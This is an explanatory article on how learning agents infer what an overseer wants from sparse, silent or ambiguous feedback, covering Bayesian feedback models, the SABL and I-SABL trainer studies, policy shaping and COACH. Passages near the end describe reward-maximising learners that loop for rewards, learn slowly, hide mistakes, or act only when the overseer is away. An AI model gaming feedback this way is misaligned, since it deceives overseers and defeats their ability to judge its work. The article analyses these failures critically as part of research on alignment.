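# Inferring an overseer's objectives when rewards are sparse or absent

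## Reward as evidence of what an overseer wants

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error how to behave. The agent might steer a robot, play a game or answer questions in a chat window. *Rewards* are the numbers that score its behaviour. They usually come from an *overseer*, the person, group or process whose wishes the agent should serve. The *objective* is what the overseer wants done.

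The difference between reward and objective matters a great deal with real overseers, though it hardly matters in textbook exercises, where a reward follows every action and matches the objective exactly. Real overseers get busy and stop giving scores, score only the final result, or give a score that several quite different wishes would explain. An agent can often still work out what the overseer wants, but it needs assumptions about how the overseer behaves.

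The standard description of a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a household robot, the state might include where the cups are and whether there is coffee in the pot. The actions are movements, and the probabilities account for events such as a cup occasionally slipping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later is multiplied by about 0.35. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

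*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a rule that can use the whole history of what the agent has seen and done, because past events help the agent work out what kind of environment it is in. Similarly, a kitchen robot with a record of when it did and did not receive rewards has more evidence of what its overseer wants than one that sees only the current state of the kitchen.

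*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *world model* for an MDP without its rewards. The term has since been used more loosely, and Zhu notes that researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. The narrow sense, a model of how the world changes and how actions affect it, is enough for inferring objectives. Such a model contains no preferences, so it can predict that a cup will break if it falls, but not whether the overseer would mind.

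### Two readings of a reward

The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual account of reward: "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent." On this reading, reward is a quantity to maximise, with no further goal behind it to infer.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is a serious argument for this reading. It holds that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true, starting from a person's preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles over them. Four of its conditions are the classic ones of utility theory: the person can compare any two prospects, the preferences are not circular, mixing both prospects with the same third one does not change their order, and any prospect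 ranked between a better and a worse one is exactly as good as some gamble over those two. The fifth condition is new and concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. A reward function that ranks prospects exactly as the person does exists if, and only if, all five conditions hold.

That theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists, but the rewards that reach the agent may not come from it. A designer with coherent preferences can still express them badly in the reward function, or stop giving rewards. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which a designer holds the preferences and the agent only receives a signal, and they point out that the designer may observe more than the agent does.

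A reward can also be read as evidence about an objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a reward function designed by a person is "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make a similar point about tasks such as answering email or running a business, where no score exists and only the user's intentions determine what counts as success. They propose training a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the reward the user would give, and then training a policy to maximise the predicted reward. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, but the agent still maximises a number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and treats the true reward as a hidden variable about which the agent has only a probability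 distribution. When that distribution is wide, maximising the average is not enough. In the book's example, a system that manages a computer network is uncertain whether the operator would approve a route change, so it may do better to explain the trade-off and ask.

What an agent learns from rewards depends on whether it treats them as the goal or as evidence of the goal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, discuss the simplest feedback, +1 for good and −1 for bad. They cite experiments in which people gave these marks according to how well a robot did compared with what they had expected. Suppose an overseer gives +1 for a half-cleared table in the first week but −1 for the same result in the fifth, after seeing the robot do better. An agent that treats the marks as the goal would conclude that the goal had changed, but one that treats them as evidence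 could infer that the overseer had wanted a clear table all along.

### Sparse, unobserved and ambiguous rewards

"The agent gets little reward" can describe several different predicaments, and the remedies differ.

A *sparse* reward is always visible but rarely informative. For example, a robot in a maze might receive 0 at every step until it receives +1 at the exit. Each 0 is accurate, since the robot has not yet escaped, but the robot may have to search for a very long time before it receives a reward that distinguishes one route from another.

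An *unobserved* reward is one that the agent's behaviour earns but the agent does not see. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves. The task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Rewards can also go unobserved because a sensor breaks or because they are provided only during training. In this setting, an unobserved reward is written ⊥ to distinguish it from a reward of 0.

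*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows why the confusion matters. An agent starts in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. A common learning method assigns high initial estimates to untried actions and lowers them when the observed reward is smaller. When rewards are always visible, this method finds the large coin. If the agent doesn't push the button, it never sees a reward that would lower its estimates, so they stay equally high for both coins and it keeps collecting the near one. Adding frequent, informative rewards along the corridor does not fix this, which is good evidence that the problem is not sparsity.

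The remaining problem is that a fully visible reward can fit several objectives. More data of the same kind may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that if two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, no number of demonstrations by that expert can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless as long as all the objectives that fit the data lead to the same outcome in use, but it becomes dangerous when the agent moves to a situation where their outcomes differ. There are also limits on which objectives any evidence could single out.

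A human overseer's silence can fit any of these cases. The agents in the corridor receive a ⊥ when a reward is missing, but a robot in a kitchen gets no such marker and has to judge whether silence means a reward of 0 or a missing reward.

### Bayes' rule for objectives

The rule for making such judgements is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Applied to objectives it reads:

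P(objective | feedback) ∝ P(objective) × P(feedback | objective)

The left side is the probability of an objective given the feedback. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent computes the product for every candidate objective, then divides each product by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1. P(objective) is the *prior*, the probability before the feedback. P(feedback | objective) is the *feedback model*, the agent's assumption about how likely the overseer is to give each signal, or none, under each possible objective. If pieces of feedback are independent given the objective, their probabilities multiply.

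The feedback model determines what feedback means. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from demonstrations, comparisons and ratings at once, makes this explicit in its design. One network represents beliefs about the reward without regard to where the evidence came from, and all interpretation happens through a separate probability formula for each type of feedback.

A widely used formula of this sort assumes that the overseer usually chooses well among options. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × r), where r is the value of the robot behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably the overseer picks the better option. If two behaviours differ in value by 1, an overseer with β = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and an overseer with β = 3 picks it about 95% of the time. With β = 0, the choices are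 random and carry no information about what the overseer wants.

Doing nothing can be one of the options. Jeon and colleagues consider a person beside a robot's off switch. Pressing the switch means "stop here", and leaving it alone means "carry on as you were". A press is therefore evidence against what the robot was about to do, and not pressing is evidence, usually weaker, in favour of it. This assumes that the person was there and paying attention.

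The two factors come mostly from past experience. A robot that has served many households has some idea of what people commonly want, and that is its prior. It can also learn how people give feedback, provided that the objective is already known for some period. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does this in a calibration stage. The researchers take four known reward functions, ask for feedback five times on each, and fit β to the answers. They then use the fitted value to infer a reward they have not told the learner. The order matters because an agent that has to guess both the objective and the overseer's habits from the same few signals can often explain those signals in more than one way.

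The agent needs a world model for two steps. To estimate how likely a reward was if the overseer wants a clear table, it has to predict what its actions did to the table and what else it could have done. Once it has assigned probabilities to the possible objectives, it has to work out what each one implies in situations where it has never received feedback. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how world models, goals and policies are related. A world model and a goal together determine a policy, and deriving that policy is planning. A policy and a world model together give evidence of a goal, which an agent uses to infer a person's wishes from their conduct.

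Their theorem shows that one can recover an approximate world model from the policy and goals of any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals. So a generally capable agent already has much of the knowledge needed to infer objectives. But the theorem doesn't rule out that an imperfect agent has learned little about rare transitions, and rare events are often the new situations in which two previously indistinguishable objectives call for different actions.

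### The robot that tidies and brings coffee

Suppose a robot tidies the table and brings coffee, and its overseer gives it a single reward. There are two candidate objectives, "tidy" and "coffee", each with a prior probability of 0.5. The overseer gives a reward if she is watching and the robot has done what she wanted, and otherwise gives nothing. Let *w* be the probability that she is watching.

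The reward had the same probability, *w*, under "tidy" and "coffee", so each objective stays at probability 0.5. The robot would learn nothing more about which half of the routine mattered even if it repeated the full routine every morning for a year.

The next morning it only tidies, and gets nothing. Under "coffee" this silence was certain. Under "tidy" it had probability 1 − *w*, the chance that the overseer was not looking. Bayes' rule then gives:

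P(tidy | silence) = (1 − *w*) / ((1 − *w*) + 1)

If the overseer watches with probability *w* = 0.2, the probability of "tidy" falls to 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and the robot has learned almost nothing. If *w* = 0.9, it falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the robot should make coffee instead. The same silence supports different conclusions because the feedback models differ. If the overseer spoke up only to correct mistakes, as some human trainers do, silence would count in favour of "tidy". A reward after tidying would have raised the probability of "tidy" to 1 at either value of *w*, because under this model nobody rewards a robot for the wrong thing.

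How much repeated silences lower the probability of "tidy" depends on whether the overseer's attention on each occasion is independent of the last. If it is, ten silent mornings at *w* = 0.2 lower the probability to about 0.10, roughly the same as after a single silence from the attentive overseer. If she was instead either present for all ten mornings or away for all ten, the ten silences count as one, and the probability stays at 0.44.

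The world model matters when the coffee tin is empty, a situation no past reward has covered. The robot can use the model to predict that no coffee will appear unless it fetches a new tin from the cupboard. The right plan therefore starts at the cupboard under "coffee" and at the table under "tidy". If the probability of "tidy" is 0.09, the robot should go to the cupboard, but if it is 0.44, it is worth doing both tasks or asking the overseer.

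The calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, the list of objectives may be too short. If the overseer might also want both jobs done together, and all three objectives start out equally likely, then silence at *w* = 0.9 leaves "coffee" at 0.48 instead of the 0.91 from the shorter list. Second, *w* may be wrong. Suppose the objective is "tidy" and the overseer looks up one time in five, but the robot's model puts *w* at 0.9. Four out of five times that the robot tidies, it will get no reward and conclude that the correct objective is unlikely. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human can end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Treating rewards as evidence therefore depends on an accurate feedback model, and getting that model right is most of the difficulty in practice.

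The first cases below involve human trainers who say nothing. The next cover signals of unknown meaning, hidden rewards, absent overseers, written reward functions and worlds with no reward at all. The last cover chat assistants, different objectives that fit the same rewards equally well, and language models that reason about their graders.

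## Trainers who stay silent and what their silence tells a learner

Many dog trainers give treats for the right behaviour and ignore the wrong one, so a dog that gets no treat has reason to try something else. Other trainers correct mistakes and otherwise keep quiet, so their silence means the dog is doing the right thing. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduces a learning method that accounts for this difference, called *Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning* (SABL).

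A longer account of the method, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), sorts trainers by when they give explicit feedback. A *balanced* trainer rewards correct actions and punishes wrong ones. A *reward-focused* trainer rewards correct actions and stays silent after wrong ones, while a *punishment-focused* trainer punishes wrong actions and stays silent after correct ones. An *inactive* trainer rarely responds. The overseer in the tidying example was reward-focused, since she gave a reward or nothing. SABL also allows for the other habits and for trainers' mistakes.

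### A model of the trainer

SABL tries to learn the trainer's *target policy*, which is the action she wants for each possible observation. In each episode the learner observes something, acts, and receives a reward, a punishment or no feedback.

The model assumes the trainer first judges whether the action matches her target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks the action was correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment. The two silence probabilities describe her strategy.

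The table shows what follows for each signal. The last two columns give the numbers for a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9.

| Signal | If the action was correct | If it was wrong | Example, correct | Example, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− | 0.14 | 0.86 |

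This trainer stays silent after a correct action if she sees that it was correct but doesn't reward it (0.95 × 0.1), or if she mistakes it for a wrong one and doesn't punish it (0.05 × 0.9). The total probability of silence is therefore 0.14. Silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action.

The learner starts by giving every action the same probability of being correct, and it always takes the most probable action. After each signal, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the trainer model as the feedback model.

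Suppose there are four possible actions, each with probability 0.25 of being the one the trainer wants. The learner tries the first and the trainer says nothing. The probability of the first action falls to about 0.05, and the other three rise to about 0.32 each. If the trainer also stays silent after the second and third actions, the probability of the fourth reaches about 0.67, even though the trainer has given no explicit signal. One reward for the fourth action would then raise its probability to about 0.97.

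If a balanced trainer stays silent with probability 0.1 whether the action was correct or not, three silences would leave all four actions at a probability of 0.25.

Inattention also weakens the evidence from silence, as it did in the tidying example. If the reward-focused trainer looks away at random half the time, the probability of silence is 0.57 after a correct action and 0.93 after a wrong one. Three silences then raise the probability that the fourth action is correct to only about 0.35.

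Explicit signals are more robust than silence because a learner with the wrong idea of the trainer's strategy still interprets rewards and punishments correctly. A reward is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, or 19 times when ε = 0.05, and the silence probabilities cancel out of that ratio. The learner does need to know which signal is a reward and which is a punishment, an assumption that the next section drops.

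### Learning the trainer's habits

A learner seldom knows its trainer's strategy in advance. Loftin and colleagues therefore developed *Inferring SABL*, or I-SABL, which treats μ+ and μ− as unknown numbers between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely at the start. It looks for the target policy that makes the whole history of signals most probable, averaged over the possible strategies.

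Checking every policy is rarely feasible. Just 12 observations and four actions allow almost 17 million policies. I-SABL instead uses *expectation maximisation*, a standard technique for estimating one unknown when the data also depend on another. It starts with a random guess at the target policy. It assumes this guess is correct and weights each pair of silence probabilities by how well it explains the history. It then uses those weights to choose a better policy, and repeats the two steps until the policy stops changing.

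The second step comes down to a simple score. For each observation, I-SABL picks the action with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where the counts are those that the action has received so far. Leaving out a scaling factor that α and β share, α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), the weight of one explicit signal. β is the average of ln(P(silence | correct) / P(silence | wrong)) over the possible strategies, with more weight on strategies that explain the history well. If the learner knew that it had the reward-focused trainer from the table, α would be 2.94 and β would be −1.82. Three silences would then count against an action almost as heavily as two punishments.

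Before any feedback arrives, β is zero, because for every strategy in which silence suggests an action was right, there is another in which it suggests equally strongly that the action was wrong. Once explicit signals such as rewards have established the correct action for a few observations, the learner can check how the trainer responded to right and wrong actions there, and use the pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. Without any explicit signals, the learner could not interpret silence, because unbroken silence fits a punishment-focused trainer watching a perfect learner just as well as a reward-focused trainer watching one that is always wrong.

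### Training a virtual dog

To see which strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats away. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The learning program had no information about how the points were arranged, so it had to learn the right direction for each one separately. Volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended a session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would.

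The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer gave explicit feedback after more than half of the correct actions and after more than half of the wrong ones. They counted 125 reward-focused sessions, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. In the reward-focused sessions, which made up more than half of the total, silence therefore usually meant that the dog had done something wrong.

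But the researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, and in the first of the two studies people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. By contrast, in three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, about 86% of the sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused. Those figures leave out sessions in which the learner got fewer than half of the answers right. Participants also earned a bonus if the learner got 90% right, which may have encouraged them to give more feedback. Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference. The proportions depend on who the trainers are, so a learner can't safely apply one group's proportions to another.

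The first volunteer study tested SABL against two methods that treat a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and choose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence and the other counted it as 0. Of the 126 participants, 71 completed at least one session. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the method that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as 0.

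The version of SABL in the study also ignored silence, because it assumed a balanced trainer, so its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit signals. Part of the reason may be that SABL kept only the last signal after each action, which let people correct a slip at once, while the other two methods added up every press of the key.

The second study is a better test of whether a learner can use a trainer's silence. It compared I-SABL with the same balanced version of SABL, and 26 of its 43 participants completed at least one session. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two methods were about equally fast at getting half or three-quarters of the answers right, and I-SABL did better only after that. This pattern would be expected if I-SABL first needs explicit signals to learn the trainer's habits.

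SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Experienced dog trainers were much more common in the second study, and about three-quarters of its sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with fewer than half in the first. A method that ignores silence gets much less information from trainers who use this strategy.

Loftin and colleagues also ran simulations in which they could control the trainer's strategy exactly. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid, and the trainer was teaching one of 192 tasks, each a combination of a goal square and types of obstacle to avoid. A world model helps a great deal here because the learner can work out the best route for each task, so a signal about a single step changes the probability of all 192 at once. The table shows the average number of steps each learner needed before the right task became the most probable.

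| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABL assuming balanced | 46.7 | 152.8 | 190.9 |
| SABL assuming reward-focused | 67.3 | 65.0 | failed in most runs |
| SABL assuming punishment-focused | 65.6 | failed in most runs | 51.3 |
| I-SABL | 44.4 | 68.7 | 76.2 |

Ignoring silence made learning two to four times slower with a reward-focused or punishment-focused trainer, but mistaking silent disapproval for approval, or the reverse, usually prevented learning altogether. In the four-action example, suppose the learner believes that its trainer is punishment-focused when she is reward-focused. It tries a wrong action, she says nothing, and the probability it assigns to that action rises from 0.25 to 0.67. The learner repeats the action, she is silent again, and the probability rises to 0.93, so the learner may never try the action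 that would have earned a reward.

I-SABL avoided this trap and needed only about 15 explicit signals from the punishment-focused trainer, because that trainer had less to punish as I-SABL improved. However, these simulated trainers followed the model exactly, which people do not do.

### Silence in Pac-Man

Another experiment seems at first to offer a simpler rule, which is to treat silence as approval. It builds on *policy shaping*, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Like SABL, this method treats feedback as evidence about which action is right, but the original version learned nothing about the trainer's wishes from silence.

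The method assumes that each mark is correct with a fixed probability C. If an action has received Δ more positive than negative marks, the probability that it is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7, one positive mark gives an action a probability of 0.7, and two give it about 0.84. An action without marks stays at 0.5. The learner multiplies this probability by the one it would have given the action based on its own experience of the game's score, then rescales. Feedback therefore guides the learner's early attempts, when it has little experience.

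Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer watched videos of the arcade game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They were silent 30% of the time on average. At first they had no instructions about what silence would mean. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The volunteers judged the same games again, mirrored so that they would not recognise them.

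The researchers measured the quality of the feedback by a learner's average score over 1,000 games. On the two boards, the learner averaged 462 and 413 with feedback from volunteers who had no instructions about silence, compared with 426 and 354 without feedback. The averages fell to 447 and 371 when volunteers were told that silence meant approval, but hardly changed, at 459 and 410, when they were told that it meant disapproval. Announcing a convention for silence can therefore make the explicit feedback worse.

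Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval worked best, even when trainers had been told that it meant disapproval. One explanation is that people tend to stay silent when they are satisfied, even when instructed otherwise.

The researchers also tried marking every action in the videos as good, whatever the volunteers had thought. This worked significantly better than marking every action as bad because, as they pointed out, the actions were better than random ones. The researchers had recorded the games by playing them, and Pac-Man won some of them, while a player that moves at random almost always dies. A learner that treats every action as good is therefore largely copying reasonably competent human play.

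The benefit may come from the prior rather than the silence. Suppose 80% of the actions in a video are good, and a volunteer stays silent after 30% of the good actions and 30% of the bad ones. An action followed by silence is then good with probability 0.8, the same as before. But policy shaping starts every action at 0.5, so treating silence as approval corrects a prior that was too low. The untrained dog was in the opposite position, because three of its four possible moves were wrong. The Pac-Man result is therefore good evidence that base rates matter, but it only weakly supports the idea that silence generally means approval.

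### Praise that fades

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that trainers' feedback depends on how well the learner has been doing. SABL, I-SABL and policy shaping all assume instead that it depends on the action and the target policy.

Researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route without crossing certain squares. Some participants were told that their dog was already good at the task, others that it was alright or bad. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (a few treats). The first step of the third round got an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if alright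 and −10.8 if good, so the sign of the feedback for the same step depended on the dog's earlier behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from state s onward. Q(s, a) − V(s) is therefore how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

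For example, suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +5 and the trainer praises it. Once the learner nearly always picks the best, the same action has an advantage of about −5 and the trainer criticises it. Meanwhile, the best action's advantage shrinks from 10 towards 0 as the learner adopts it, so the trainer stops praising it.

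Silence can mislead a learner that takes it as disapproval. With the reward-focused trainer from the first table, two silences more than cancel one reward, and nine more than cancel five. If she praises a trick five times and then stops because she considers it learned, a SABL learner with fixed settings will eventually abandon it. I-SABL can revise its estimate of μ+ as silences after correct actions accumulate, but it still assumes one strategy for the whole session, a limit Loftin and colleagues acknowledge. In their first volunteer study, about 85% of sessions kept to one strategy, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant described overlooking mistakes while the dog was new and punishing them later, which changed the meaning of silence during the session.

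MacGlashan and colleagues propose an alternative, COACH (*Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans*). It treats each signal as an estimate of the advantage and makes recent actions more or less likely in proportion. Silence counts as zero and changes nothing, so a learned behaviour survives when the praise stops. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An older method, TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's numerical feedback, tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration, a burst of rewards had taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball. One more reward for staying still made it drive off, because that reward was smaller than the burst and lowered TAMER's prediction for staying still.

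COACH loses any information silence could provide about untried actions. The better approach depends on the stage of training. Early on, when most actions are wrong, silence from a reward-focused trainer is valuable evidence that an action was wrong. Later, silence may only mean that the learner has met her expectations.

Those expectations depend on what the trainer thinks the learner can do, and she may be mistaken. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of learning programs and asked what they thought was happening. In interviews with nine observers, some inferred goals that the program did not have, such as reaching the exit as safely as possible, though nothing in its reward concerned safety. A trainer with that belief might mistake a detour for deliberate caution and say nothing, and the learner could not know why she was silent.

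### Rewards as messages

All these methods rest on the idea that people use rewards to tell a learner something, not to reinforce good behaviour. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using *positive reward cycles*, in which a learner can return to where it started with a net gain in reward. If an owner gives her dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house, a dog that takes the biscuits as a sign of the right direction will reach the door, while one that only wants biscuits should walk up and down the path for ever.

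In the first experiment, 39 participants rated single steps by virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, where the aim was to reach the house without entering the garden. Of these participants, 36 gave ratings that contained at least one positive reward cycle. A dog could walk most of the path, return through the garden and finish with an average net reward of 1.2, slightly more than the best treat on the scale.

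In three further studies, each with 180 participants, people trained programs that either maximised reward or treated it as a sign of the correct action. All the programs learned to stay on the path, but those that treated reward as a sign were more likely to learn the complete task. Participants did not cut back their rewards even when they saw a program going in circles to collect them.

Among the reward-maximising programs, those that planned with a world model were harder to teach than those without one, because they were better at finding the cycles. A world model helps an agent serve its overseer only if the agent is right about what her rewards mean. People also seem to expect each other to interpret feedback. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports experiments in which people expected a harmless punishment with a message to work as well as a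 harmful one.

The first experiment by Ho and colleagues also revealed a problem for SABL. One group of 15 participants gave feedback roughly as SABL's trainer model assumes, rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted tile, even in the wrong direction. SABL would treat those rewards as strong evidence that the step was the right one, when the trainer meant only that it was allowed.

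*Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) relaxes the assumption that only the best action deserves praise. In its model, as an action gets further from the one the trainer prefers, the chance of a reward falls along a bell-shaped curve and the chance of a punishment rises. Otherwise the trainer stays silent. If she rewards the best action 90% of the time and punishes terrible ones 30% of the time, and the curve has a width of one step, she is silent after about 10% of perfect actions, 33% of those one step off and 62% of those two steps off. The learner can therefore use silence as a rough sign of how far off it was. The method learns the width of the curve along with the target policy. The researchers report that it outperformed I-SABL when 40 trainers taught a virtual dog to choose among six positions, and in a separate task on lighting preferences.

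Even a richer model of key presses leaves out much of what people convey. A trainer who presses nothing may still be frowning, and Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, is working on ways for robots to combine such non-verbal cues with explicit feedback. Feedback also isn't always about the last action. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating all feedback as interchangeable, since a person may be correcting an action, a mistaken guess about the goal or a general preference, or marking the limits of acceptable help. If an overseer objects when a robot puts her cup in the dishwasher, she may want this cup left out, or she may not want the robot to touch her things at all, and her silence when it clears away the plates the next day means something different in each case.

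Some current systems don't interpret silence. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from how users react to its answers. It treats silence, or moving on without comment, as no clear verdict, as does SABL's balanced setting. This approach discards useful evidence when users have consistent habits, but it avoids counting silence as satisfaction when a user has given up.

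## Feedback signals whose meaning the learner must work out

I-SABL could infer what a trainer's silence meant because the meanings of the reward and punishment keys were built in. A home robot may not have even that information when its overseer waves, sighs or says an unfamiliar word. It then has to infer both what she wants and how she expresses it from the same few signals.

*A social learning formalism* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) treats all such signals as *information sources*, from which a learner can guess what a person wants. These include button presses, gestures, remarks, glances, demonstrations, recordings of brain activity and even a reward function written by a programmer. The paper sketches algorithms for making these guesses but reports no experiments.

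### Rival accounts of the same signal

An *interpretation hypothesis* is a feedback model that the learner can test and drop, giving one possible account of how a signal relates to what the overseer wants. Suppose the overseer has a plus button and a minus button. She might be comparing the robot's latest action with the best possible action, with the best she has seen, or with the robot's last two or last seven actions. A plus after a mediocre action means "keep doing this" under some of these hypotheses and only "better than before" under others.

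The accounts also predict different sequences of button presses, so they can be tested. If the robot repeats an action that has just earned a plus, an overseer who rewards good performance should press plus again, while one who rewards improvement should not. If each prediction holds 90% of the time and the two accounts start out equally likely, a repeat that earns no plus raises the probability that the overseer rewards improvement from 0.5 to 0.9.

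Every learning algorithm is built on an assumption about what feedback means, whether or not its designer wrote it down. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) examines the assumption behind a learner that maximises the number of pluses it receives minus the number of minuses. If the overseer gives more pluses than minuses, and stops giving feedback once the robot has learned the task, the robot can collect more by learning slowly. It can also gain by hiding a mistake, or by secretly making a mess and then cleaning it up. If the designer sees these tricks as failures, then the designer was wrong about how the overseer uses pluses and minuses. Imitation also rests on assumptions. For example, an overseer may eat sweets in front of the television even though they damage her teeth. A learner that finds a faster way to damage teeth has copied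 her behaviour without learning what she wants.

Because the objective and the account are both unknown, the learner gives a probability to every pair of the two and updates all the pairs together:

P(objective, account | signal) ∝ P(objective, account) × P(signal | objective, account)

To find the probability of an objective, the learner adds up the probabilities of the pairs that combine that objective with a possible meaning of the feedback. Evidence about the objective then changes the learner's beliefs about what the feedback means, and vice versa. Suppose the overseer says "good robot" when a basketball lands just short of the hoop. If she wants the ball as close to the hoop as possible, she may mean that it was a good throw. But if the robot finds out that she only cares whether the ball goes in, her remark needs another explanation, perhaps that the throw was closer than the previous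 one.

### Using a learned task to interpret a new signal

Past experience helps most when the learner already understands one source of information reasonably well. In Cederborg and Oudeyer's scheme, a robot might first learn a simple task from demonstrations while recording the overseer's remarks, facial expressions and button presses, which it can't yet interpret. Once it knows the task, it goes back through the record, compares what it did at each moment with the right action, and looks for signals that tend to follow mistakes. It can then learn from those signals in tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

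Demonstrations can be unreliable too, and the same procedure helps with them. An overseer who is teaching a robot to throw a ball may miss often, so the robot needs many demonstrations. Once it has learned the throw, it can tell which demonstrations failed and what expression she made afterwards. On a harder task, it can ignore demonstrations that end with that expression, and so learn from fewer demonstrations.

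Cederborg and Oudeyer also consider an overseer whose evaluations are wrong 10% of the time because she can't see some object. The robot can learn the task despite these errors, use what it learned to mark each past evaluation as right or wrong, and train a detector that predicts from camera images when her view is blocked. This works only if she sometimes sees the object. If a cupboard door always hides it, she will misjudge the same actions every time, and the robot will learn her mistake as part of the task.

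### What the overseer would want if she knew more

An overseer who can't see everything may approve of something she would reject if she could. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore define success by her *informed preferences*, which are what a better-informed version of her would think best for the real, uninformed overseer. This version knows all the facts and concepts that the real overseer lacks but would consider relevant to the robot's choice if she learned of them.

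A robot sweeps dust under the rug, and its overseer is pleased because the floor looks clean. If she wants a clean flat, learning about the dust would change her mind, but if she only wants the place to look presentable before her guests arrive, it might not. The robot can find out which she wants by sweeping the dust under the rug while she watches. A robot that maximises praise would instead wait until she had left the room, because she might disapprove if she saw.

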